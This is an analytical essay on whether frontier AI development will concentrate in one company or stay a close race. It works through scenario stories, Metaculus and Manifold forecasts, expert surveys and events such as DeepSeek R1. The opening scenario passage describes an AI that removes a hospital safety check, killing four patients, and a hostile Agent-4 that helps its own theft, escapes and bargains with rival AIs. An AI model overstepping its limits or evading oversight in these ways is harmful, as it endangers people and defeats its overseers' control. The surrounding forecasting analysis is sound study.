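OpenBrain's lead then grows, mainly because its rivals are more careful. It is the first to let its model reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in words. NeuroMorph quickly does the same, but its model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with OpenBrain's 3%. Elaris devotes 7% and sticks to readable reasoning for longer, which is so much less efficient that it falls behind even though it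 has more computing power.

Veld doesn't say how many months OpenBrain gains. He shows knowledge passing between the followers when Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research into how models work to build a safer version of the faster kind of reasoning. Elaris's own research speeds up immediately. This is close to what the critic of *AI 2027* expected, except that both companies are trying to catch the leader.

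In October the two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris, merge because they fear losing to OpenBrain and because a leaked memo has revealed that Agent-4 may be hostile. NeuroMorph's chief executive becomes president, its shareholders get 40% of the combined company, and Elaris's Elara-3 becomes the only flagship model. The merger reduces the number of leading US companies from three to two.

Before the government shuts Agent-4 down, China secretly obtains a copy with Agent-4's help. DeepCent's AI uses what it learns from the copy to overtake the Americans in early November. The President responds by using the Defense Production Act to move OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, a follower whose AI appears safer in tests. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same law moves computing power from the followers to the leader instead. By December the United States is narrowly ahead again, and the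 lead has passed from OpenBrain to DeepCent to Elaris in about three months.

The AIs at the end are harder to count than the companies. Elara-3, DeepCent's Deep-2 and the escaped Agent-4 have separate goals and bargain over the future as three parties. Governments run copies of Agent-4, but these share its goals and so aren't additional parties. The three AIs come from only two independent lines, because DeepCent built its model from the stolen Agent-2, which OpenBrain also used to develop its later models. The three also design a fourth AI, an enforcer again called Consensus-1.

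Veld was surprised that his story ended so much like the slowdown ending when its middle was so different. He had tried leaving Consensus-1 out, and had tried having it serve many nations' interests, but ran into problems both times. He didn't know whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination. All three stories end with rival AIs designing a common enforcer, but Veld took the idea from *AI 2027*, so the similarity is weak evidence that a close race would end that way.

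He was more confident that a close race would make it harder for companies to slow down, lead them to release powerful models sooner to attract customers and investors, and make the models differ more from one another. Early release could make people safer, because the public and the government would see the dangers sooner. In the story, the hospital deaths are one reason the government acts so quickly against Agent-4.

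A reader suggested naming the real companies next. The reader counted four or five at the US frontier (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and possibly Meta) and proposed a separate story for each possible leader, because they behave differently. This is a good suggestion because the plot depends so much on how careful each company is. Real names would also make the forecasts easier to check, since nobody can say in 2027 whether the fictional Elaris or NeuroMorph fell behind.

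### Plan A and the team's later posts

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. It describes a future its authors want, in which the US and Chinese governments take decisive action and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without that action.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also recommends that "multiple companies across multiple countries" advance slowly and safely instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except the trained models, so that outsiders could check their work.

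This much openness would narrow the gaps between companies. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo had pictured the leader as the project with the most secret discoveries. Under Plan A, almost all of those discoveries would be public, and a company could lead mainly by having more computing power or training its models better. The policy would then produce several companies at a similar level, whether or not the industry would have done so without it.

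According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a late-July interview from 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths is safe. He considers Plan A the least bad plan he knows of, though he may still think it unlikely.

In the slowdown ending, the President combines six US projects into one. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that this ending was its guess at the most likely way for humans to stay in control, starting from the same events as the race ending, and not a recommendation. The plan is therefore not a reversal of that ending, since someone could expect a government to merge the companies in an emergency and still prefer that it kept them separate.

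One reader thought Plan A had overlooked a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that politicians who believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need a treaty with China would hardly leave it in private hands, and that a takeover would be popular with voters who disliked AI companies. Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument about national security. This is a serious problem for the plan, because the political alarm that makes a treaty possible could also lead the government to take over the companies the plan relies on.

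The team's planning work gives some indication of the lead it expects without a treaty. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranked plans by the political will they needed and the time they would give for safety work. Plan A would provide about ten years through international cooperation. In Plan B, the US government would secure one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading company's own lead, which Greenblatt put at two to nine months. This estimate was close to the range in *AI 2027*, published six months earlier.

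Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*. Its supplement on alignment partly takes the Plan C point of view, which an AI Futures Project author explained means assuming much less lead time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers what the leading project should do if it is so far ahead that it can pause early and still have time for safety work later. It calls such a large lead "pretty unlikely in Plan C". A lead of a few months might not count as that large, so the remark doesn't necessarily contradict Greenblatt's earlier range. But it suggests that the team wasn't planning around a company with a lead as long as OpenBrain's at its longest.

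Most of the team's other posts after July are proposals or forecasts about dates. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August, offers tentative ideas for domestic regulation. An update later that month covers methods for predicting when AI will automate coding. The clearest statement about the number of leading companies is still Lifland's comment to Filan in August that a close race seemed more likely than it had when the team wrote *AI 2027*, though he didn't give a probability.

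## Forecasting platforms and expert surveys

Scenario writers rarely put a probability on how many companies will lead, but users of forecasting platforms do. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, the forecast probability that advanced AI will lead to a singleton fell from 50% in October 2024 to 33% in November 2025. Few people answered, so the fall is only weak evidence that forecasters changed their minds. Expert surveys provide even less evidence, because none of the main ones asked the same question about concentration before and after 2022.

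### What the singleton forecast measures

The Metaculus question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton?* opened on 10 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, so there are no forecasts from before the release to compare. The question will resolve yes if, within five years of the first transformative AI, more than half of world economic output comes from the single most powerful AI system. To count as transformative, AI must raise economic growth to 20–30% a year. The forecast stood at 45% in about August 2024, when Jacob Pfau, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted the question's terms.

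This threshold is hard to meet. If world output grows by 20% a year for five years, it becomes 2.5 times as large, and the added output makes up 60% of the total. To meet the threshold, one AI system would have to produce about 84% of the added output, assuming it takes over none of the work people already did. At 30% growth, the system would have to produce about 68%.

The Metaculus question's terms also differ from Bostrom's definition of a singleton. A world government that ran a hundred different AIs would meet his definition, but the question would probably resolve "no". If one company's model did most of the world's work for thousands of competing customers, the question would resolve "yes" even if nobody controlled the world.

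### Whether forecasters changed their minds

An early Metaculus forecast from 51 users was 50%. The forecast was also 50% in October 2024 and February 2025, with 54 forecasters, but had fallen to 33% by November 2025, with 59 forecasters.

In the 54-person reading, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 17% to 74%. When forecasts are this scattered, few are near the median, so it can move a long way if a handful of people join or change their answers.

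If the five people who joined after February 2025 all gave low answers and nobody else changed theirs, an ordinary median would move down two and a half places in the list of 54 old answers. If the answers between 17% and 50% were evenly spaced, the median would drop to about 44%, which would account for roughly a third of the actual fall. The rest would have to come from people who revised their forecasts.

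But Metaculus doesn't use an ordinary median. It gives newer forecasts more weight:

weight ∝ e^√n

Here n is 1 for the oldest forecast and 59 for the newest. The five newest forecasts together carry about 32% of the weight. If all five were below 33%, they could lower the median from 50% to 33% even if none of the other 54 people had updated their forecasts.

A similar forecast shows how much a small crowd's median can fluctuate. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024), the median probability fell from 7% to 3% by July 2025 and was back at 6% in November.

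| Date | Chance of a singleton | Chance that one company dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% (54 forecasters) | 7% (32 forecasters) |
| July 2025 | – | 3% (58 forecasters) |
| November 2025 | 33% (59 forecasters) | 6% (70 forecasters) |
| June 2026 | – | 5% (78 forecasters) |

The temporary fall from 7% to 3% divided the odds by 2.4, a larger change than the fall from 50% to 33%, which divided them by two. If forecasters had become much more doubtful about a single winner, one would also expect the forecast for a dominant company to be clearly lower by November 2025, but it was down by only one percentage point.

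The distant deadline makes both forecasts less reliable. The singleton question closes in 2035 and is due to resolve in 2050, so nobody will earn or lose points on the final answer for a long time, and forecasters have little reason to update. Some of the 59 forecasts may therefore date from 2023. If many people have changed their minds without updating their entries, the forecasts could fail to reflect it.

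Unclear wording also adds noise to the forecasts. Pfau guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus were ambiguous enough to shift his own probability by more than ten points. He guessed two-thirds for Manifold, a rival site where people bet play money. It is hard to see how anyone resolving the singleton question would decide which AI system produced a piece of economic output, especially when several systems had worked on it.

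The drop to 33% is in the direction one would expect after three years of close competition. It might reflect a real change of view, but it could also have come from five people answering differently.

### A one-in-three chance and a one-in-twenty chance

Metaculus users put the chance of a singleton at 33% but the chance of a dominant company at about 5%, which seems odd. An AI system that produced half the world's output would probably make its owner the dominant company, unless a government owned it or nobody did.

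The singleton forecast assumes that AI has raised growth to at least 20% a year, while the company forecast assumes only that AGI arrived five years earlier. Metaculus users don't expect such rapid growth to follow AGI. In October 2026, their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, and the upper quartile was 11.6%.

If growth of 20% or more has, say, a 15% chance, and a singleton has a 33% chance given that growth, the chance of both is about 5%, and the two forecasts can both be reasonable. But the 33% applies only to a future that the same website's users consider unlikely, so it isn't a forecast of the overall chance that AI will produce a singleton.

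Metaculus users also think a company is unlikely to gain power by force. On will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), they put the chance at 6% in November 2025 and 5% in June 2026. Christiano had similar doubts in 2014.

### The 64% on Manifold

Manifold's market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* stood at 64% in April 2025, well above the Metaculus forecast. It resolves yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. This is easier than producing half the world's output, since a lead of a few weeks might be enough if the first superintelligence gained power quickly.

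Only 18 people had traded, and the amount shown was 321 units of play money, less than a third of what Manifold offers a new user. The price, the number of traders and the amount were all unchanged in December 2025, so apparently nobody had traded for eight months. Some of the bets may be much older, because one comment describes ChatGPT as less than 20 weeks old and so was probably written in about April 2023 or earlier.

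The market doesn't close until 2300, so traders have little reason to correct a price they think is wrong. Its price is therefore very weak evidence of what people expected in 2025, and no evidence that Manifold and Metaculus users disagreed.

### Counting frontier labs

Forecasts with a near deadline should be more informative, because forecasters soon learn whether they were right. In May 2023, Metaculus published *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023). The median forecast was 5.2 labs with 27 forecasters. It rose to 5.6 in September 2025, with 52 forecasters, and to 6 in November, with 67. In December, the forecast on a Manifold copy of the question was 6.5.

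A related Manifold market, on whether three or more "Frontier AI Labs" would issue a joint statement, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the labs that qualified in April 2023. It also lists Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as labs that would qualify if their training compute grew about tenfold. The definition therefore seems to depend on training compute rather than model performance.

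The forecast rose by less than one lab. In November 2025, weeks before the deadline, the middle half of Metaculus' forecast still ran from 4.6 to 8.1 labs. That range is surprisingly wide, since most of the models that could count must already have existed by then. The forecasters were probably disagreeing more about the definition, or about how much computing power companies had secretly used, than about the future.

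Of the four likely newcomers, only Meta was among the eight companies within about six months of the frontier on Epoch AI's index in August 2026. The eight also included xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all founded in 2023, but not Microsoft, one of the original frontier labs. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the right number of labs and still been wrong about half the names.

Traders on Manifold's *Will xAI AI be a Major AI Lab by 2025?* also doubted xAI, at one point giving it a 31% chance of being commonly seen as the equal of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on 1 January 2025. This market had 165 traders and about 200 times as much play money as the one on a single superintelligence, but its outcome depended on a subjective judgement.

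Metaculus users correctly expected frontier AI development to spread to other countries. PeterWildeford's *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* opened in May 2023 and resolved as yes that September, with a final forecast of 85%. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) had a narrower condition. It resolved as yes on 28 May 2024, one year into its two-and-a-half-year window, with a final forecast of 83% from 136 people. That month, a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

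### New companies at the frontier

Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) is a forecast of how many companies will join the leading labs within two years of starting. With 14 forecasters, it gave a 44% chance of at most one such company and a 38% chance of two or three. In November 2025, with 33 forecasters, two or three was slightly more likely, at 45% to 40%. By June 2026, with 41 forecasters, at most one was again more likely, at 50% to 33%.

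Despite these changes, the crowd's expected number of new leading labs has stayed close to two throughout. It was about 2.2 at first and 2.0 in June 2026, if each range is counted as its midpoint.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, is much more pessimistic about newcomers. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, which it published in August 2026, gave forecasts for six well-funded new companies, several led by famous researchers. Under its criteria, a company reaches the frontier when a model it has released is in the top five on a recognised index. A company that keeps its models private can qualify through reporting and independent expert assessment.

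| Company | Founded | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | November 2027 | April 2031 | July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | June 2028 | October 2031 | Never |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | July 2028 | January 2032 | June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | August 2029 | October 2036 | Never |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | June 2029 | January 2038 | Never |
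| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | September 2030 | June 2039 | Never |

"Never" means that FutureSearch gives the company at least a 10% chance of never getting there.

FutureSearch gives each of the six companies less than a 10% chance of reaching the frontier within two years of its founding, the limit in the Metaculus question. Metaculus users give about even odds that at least two new labs will do so before 2030. The two groups may define a leading lab differently, and companies that don't exist yet could also qualify. But if FutureSearch is right about these six, it's hard to see where two new leading labs would come from.

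The chance that at least one newcomer succeeds is higher than the chance that any particular one does. FutureSearch gives five of the six at least a 10% chance of reaching the frontier by the end of August 2029. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one had reached it by then would be at least 41%. The real figure could be lower, because the same obstacle could stop them all. The number of frontier developers could therefore grow even if each newcomer will probably fail.

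FutureSearch is pessimistic about the newcomers mainly because they lack resources. It forecasts that Thinking Machines will have the most computing capacity among them at the end of 2028, at 0.9 gigawatts, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten gigawatts. It expects Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $8 billion, to have the most total capital by then, at $12.5 billion. FutureSearch puts that at about a tenth of what OpenAI raised in its latest funding round.

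The first models from these companies were also well behind the leading models. Thinking Machines' Inkling ranked thirteenth on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scored 30 when the fifth-placed model scored 54.

FutureSearch's writer argues that anyone who invests in these companies must doubt that AI will soon automate its own improvement. He expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence by the time a newcomer has anything serious. This fits his timelines, which put superhuman abilities around 2031, close to the median dates for the three fastest newcomers to reach the frontier. But investors can make money even if a company never reaches the frontier. The article itself describes Thinking Machines as the newcomer most likely to become a great business without doing so.

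Leaderboards may also be a poor way to judge companies trying different approaches. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, doesn't think language models will lead to human-level AI, and his company's systems wouldn't appear on an index of text models. Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, is building systems that learn from experience instead of human data. If such an approach worked, its developer might suddenly reach the frontier. FutureSearch's wide ranges allow for this, but its medians suggest that it considers this unlikely before the mid-2030s.

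### Who will build the first AGI

Metaculus opened the question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* in August 2025. An early forecast from 61 people gave Alphabet (Google's parent company) a 35% chance, OpenAI 21% and Anthropic 18%. By June 2026, with 78 forecasters, Alphabet was at 33%, OpenAI at 22% and Anthropic at 26%. Their combined chance rose from 74% to 81%, so forecasters had become more confident that one of the three would be first, but not about which one.

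Different Manifold markets had different favourites. In *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, OpenAI and Microsoft together led with 31% in April 2025, ahead of Google with 20% and Anthropic with 16%. In November OpenAI still led, with 29% to Google's 24%. But The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two other Manifold markets.

Even if many companies have a real chance of building AGI first, there could still be a single winner. None of these forecasts measures how far ahead the first company would be, which could be a week or several years.

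Forecasts of how long takeoff will last are more helpful here. In October 2026, the median forecast from 357 Metaculus users was 28 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence, and the middle half of the forecast ranged from about 8 to 117 months. A two-month lead would be 7% of the median and about a quarter of the 8 months. By Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag, the forecast implies at least a 75% chance that takeoff would be too long for a developer with that lead to finish before its rival starts. But weak AGI is a lower bar than human-level AI, so the forecast probably overstates the length of takeoff as Bostrom defined it.

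Metaculus also has a question about the kind of state-led project that Aschenbrenner predicted, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020). In July 2025, the median forecast was June 2027. By October 2026, it had moved eight months later, to February 2028, which was still only 16 months away.

In October 2026, the forecasters gave a government project only an 11% chance of building the first AGI, almost the same as an earlier 10% in Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021). They put the chance that the builder would be part of a for-profit corporation at 87%. Their median date for general AI was November 2030, so they seem to expect a national programme to start more than two years before AGI arrives, but a company to build it first. The public-private venture that Aschenbrenner thought most likely might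 fit both forecasts, though it's unclear how Metaculus would classify it.

In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029. They thought companies were even less likely to combine voluntarily. In June 2026, they gave an 8% chance that before 2031 OpenAI would use the clause in its Charter about helping a rival.

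### Surveys before ChatGPT

The most direct question about concentration comes from a November 2020 poll on the forum LessWrong. *AGI Predictions* asked users for the probability that a single AGI or AGI project would achieve a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense. Any user could answer by clicking on a scale, which also displayed other users' answers. One reader suggested hiding these answers until people had voted, because seeing them could easily influence their votes.

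The poll's respondents were a self-selected group with an unusual interest in AI, and the discussion under the poll was mostly about extinction. The poll is a better record of how people framed the question in 2020 than of what experts believed.

The poll's definition of an arms race shows how much the idea of a close race has changed. It counted a race if, two years before superintelligence, at least two competing projects were within two years of each other. The eight leading companies in August 2026 were all well within two years of each other. The poll asked about a race and a decisive winner separately, so a respondent could predict both.

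For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide 100% among six possible explanations. One was the "Superintelligence" scenario, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.

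The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. The middle half of the answers for the "Superintelligence" scenario ranged from 5% to 20%. Respondents rated their confidence low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. This suggests that specialists were coming to see the single-AI scenario as less likely more than two years before ChatGPT. The result is consistent with Kokotajlo's impression in 2019 that he was defending an unfashionable view.

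But Clarke and colleagues warned that these researchers might have raised their estimates for other scenarios rather than become more sceptical of a fast takeoff. Suppose a researcher first gives a runaway AI a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and all other scenarios combined another 4%, so the runaway AI accounts for half of the total. If the researcher later raises the estimate for the other scenarios to 12%, the runaway AI's share falls to a quarter, although its own chance is still 4%.

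The result also depends on respondents' memory of their earlier views. The survey cannot give the probability of a unipolar outcome, because it covers only futures with a catastrophe. The blog Astral Codex Ten noted that the respondents already worked on AI safety and governance, unlike those in earlier surveys of AI experts in general.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has forecasts from October 2022, one month before ChatGPT, by both experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record). This would have made it a good baseline, but its AI forecasts covered subjects such as catastrophic risk, spending and algorithmic progress, so any evidence on concentration is indirect.

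The superforecasters' spending forecasts implied that the frontier would stay cheap enough for many companies to join, although nobody asked them to draw that conclusion. As Hadshar reported in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, they expected spending of $35 million in 2024, growing by 6% to 11% a year. Even at the faster rate, it would reach only about $65 million in 2030. Epoch AI's default assumptions were $60 million in 2023 and growth of 34% to 91% a year, which would bring it to roughly $470 million to $5.6 billion in 2030. Far fewer companies could pay amounts near the top of that range.

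### Surveys that span 2022

The research group AI Impacts approached 1,634 AI researchers for a survey in 2016 and ran new rounds in 2022 and 2023, so its surveys could measure how opinions changed after ChatGPT. Its main questions were about when AI would be able to do particular tasks and how bad the consequences might be, rather than how many developers there would be.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded some of the early forecasts about specific tasks. It found, for example, that AI did not yet provide telephone banking services as well as a human, although the researchers had expected it to by 2022. These results help with judging forecasts of technical progress, but they don't show how many companies the researchers expected to make that progress.

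The questions about extinction don't show how concentrated respondents expected AI development to be either. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, said in *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that the survey asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace, the lead researcher, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered the risk a concern. Both points are reasonable, but van Erven's matters more for concentration because two people could give the same chance of extinction while one imagined a single runaway AI and the other a war between many AIs.

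The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. A panel is in principle the best design for tracking changes in forecasts, because returning to the same experts removes the problem of changing respondents. This one began too late to show what the experts thought before ChatGPT, and it doesn't focus on the number of leading developers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a project on forecasting AI capabilities. That paper's own survey, which the institute helped to produce, is about AI's effects on the economy.

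One questionnaire, *Instructions*, did ask experts directly about the number of developers. Written for a project on AI scenarios, it offered three possibilities: widely shared development, several large companies keeping pace with one another, and one organisation with a significant lead. The question is close to what a before-and-after comparison needs, but respondents rated each possibility separately, from very unlikely to very likely, so they could call all three likely. The form also defined "very unlikely" as 5–20% in one place and 0–10% in another. Its organiser wanted material for building scenarios and told respondents that it was not a forecast.

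## Which events changed the forecasts

Forecasters have rarely explained why they changed their minds about how many companies will lead in AI. When they have, they have mostly cited DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI's loss of its clear lead. The main evidence that other events, such as the rise of xAI, changed forecasts is their timing, which is weak evidence because so much happened within two years.

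### Rivals match GPT-4

At the end of 2023, nine months after GPT-4 was released, no other company had produced a better model, and the software developer Simon Willison wondered what OpenAI knew that everyone else didn't. A year later, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) was relieved that the situation had "changed completely". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to outrank the original GPT-4 on Arena. Anthropic's Claude 3 models followed within weeks. By the end of December, 18 organisations, including Princeton University, had models ranked above the original GPT-4.

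Willison had changed his mind about whether other companies could build such a model, but he wasn't forecasting how many would lead in future. The model they had overtaken was 21 months old by then, and OpenAI had since released GPT-4o and o1. The number of developers that have overtaken a given model can also only go up.

The end of GPT-4's lead was also compatible with quite different forecasts, since Aschenbrenner still expected the leading companies to pull apart.

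### The rise of xAI

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, and the company released its Grok 2 model in August 2024. That October, *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, according to the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI report, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B had all equalled OpenAI's GPT-4o, or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks.

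xAI is good evidence that a newcomer with enough money could get close to the frontier in little over a year, which many traders on Manifold had doubted. But it is hard to find a forecaster who gave xAI as the reason for expecting more leading companies.

xAI also failed to keep its position. In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked it second of five US companies for computing power but fourth for the quality of its models. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), by that spring xAI couldn't use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. Anyone who had changed a forecast because of xAI's rise would have had reason to partly reverse the change.

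### DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Three other developers had reasoning models available before the end of the year.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
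| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |

R1 caused by far the biggest shock, although DeepSeek had let the public try a preview two months earlier. The full version had downloadable weights and scores comparable to o1's. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* lists R1 at 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, against 79.2% for o1, and at 49.2% on a test of fixing software bugs, against 48.9%. These margins are too small to show that R1 was better. The contest has 30 questions, so 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one question.

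Within two weeks of the release, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. Altman replied that OpenAI would continue to produce better models but would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Fortune, 2025).

This is the clearest case of someone revising a forecast of the lead in response to a particular event. Altman still expected OpenAI to be in front, but by less than before. The lead did shrink, from almost a year for GPT-4 to about seven months for OpenAI's longest lead after his answer.

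State of AI also cited R1's scores in explaining a forecast that a Chinese developer would reach first place on a major leaderboard. Ranking first on only one kind of task wouldn't count. In October 2026, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) listed Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index and Google first on Arena, so no Chinese company led either.

But R1 can't have completely surprised Benaich. His October 2024 report had predicted that an open alternative to o1 would beat o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and he later counted R1 as proof that he was right. In his view, R1 also helped to justify a bolder forecast.

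Some responses to R1 were about countries rather than companies. A March 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described multipolarity in AI as becoming "unstoppable" (RSIS, 2025). It cited answers from xAI's chatbot Grok 3, which first predicted a world divided between the United States and China, then a multipolar one when asked to suppose that China would cooperate with most other nations. These answers are hardly evidence, since the second mostly followed from how the question was put.

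Investors also reacted, and Nvidia's market value fell by about $593 billion on 27 January. In his next annual review, *2025* (Willison, 2025), Willison attributed the fall to panic that AI might not be an American monopoly. This is an inference from timing, and investors might instead have feared that good models would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. The share price soon recovered.

### OpenAI loses its clear lead

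Commentators disagree about when OpenAI lost its lead. Kahn wrote in an October 2024 headline that it had largely vanished, while Willison wrote that OpenAI was still "the undisputed leader" in 2024 and lost its lead in 2025. The release of o1, a month before Kahn's article, partly explains the disagreement. Kahn noted that OpenAI kept an edge in reasoning, but he based his headline on comparisons with the older GPT-4o. Once reasoning became the main measure of a good model, OpenAI looked well ahead again.

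By late 2025, the leading companies were releasing models within weeks of one another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December. That month, OpenAI also declared a "Code Red" and delayed new projects to focus on competing with Google.

Users often ranked the models differently from the benchmarks. Second Thoughts described a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding agents. But OpenAI led Epoch AI's index from December to June. FutureSearch thought Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the best model overall, but considered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "effectively tied". By spring 2026, many insiders were moving back to OpenAI's tools.

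In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a co-author of *AI 2027* attributed the close race to "OpenAI faltering", whereas Altman had been responding to a follower's success. These explanations lead to different forecasts because a leader that faltered may recover, but followers that have learned to copy quickly can probably do it again.

The AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the lead to 0–2 months in February 2026 but did not say why. The timing suggests that the three releases of the previous winter played a part, but the project could also have formed this impression gradually over the whole year.

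Companies that buy AI services had also begun to plan for changes of leader. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026) reported that corporate IT teams were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch suppliers. Their behaviour is more informative than most commentary because they stood to lose money if they guessed wrong. But they were planning only for the length of a contract, and a company can be wise to stay flexible even if it thinks one supplier will probably stay ahead.

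### How followers catch up

Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. TeamDay's *State of AI 2026*, a summary of a January 2026 podcast, quotes a guest who expected no company to have a technology that the others lacked, because researchers "are frequently changing jobs, changing labs". FutureSearch thought OpenAI would have had the strongest staff of any AI company if so many people hadn't left. But the biggest companies also recruit from smaller ones and from universities, so these moves help the leaders too.

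Companies behind the frontier also learn from what other developers publish. On the same podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, had surpassed DeepSeek in some areas by using techniques DeepSeek had published. This helps explain why several Chinese companies got close to the frontier at about the same time.

A follower can sometimes work out an unpublished method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and had beaten all its rivals in a competition. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program within seven months. The team's version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and by a rough estimate needed half as much computing power to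 train.

Knowing that something is possible helps a rival, which can then put all its effort into one approach. Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1, according to hearsay reported in an Epoch article. Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025, so a follower may have the method long before the public can see it.

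Reaching a given level of AI performance also gets cheaper over time. In March 2023, Willison's laptop could barely run a model of GPT-3's quality. By the end of 2024, the same laptop could run models he considered as good as GPT-4. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V3 model for around $5.5 million, although Epoch's writer warned that many claims about R1's low cost were exaggerated. Falling costs help followers match last year's best models, but the leader can use the same savings to build better ones.

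Finally, money was plentiful and chips were for sale. Second Thoughts estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Hundreds of AI startups had raised at least $100 million, but only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars that a frontier model now costs. Abundant capital can explain how xAI was able to become a leading developer, but it also increased the amount a company must spend to remain one.

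### A tenth of the computing power

Many followers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considered three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power might make up the difference.

A poorer company could invent better methods. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to find more efficient ones, and DeepSeek has found several. But AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so richer companies can test more ideas. They can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for lower prices in China. Epoch's writer thought richer companies were more likely to innovate faster.

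A follower could save some research by copying the leader, but it would still have to train a new model, even if it knew exactly what to do. If training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. The leader can also copy the follower, particularly when the follower publishes its work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still used much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models, which suggests that copying had not replaced much of their own research.

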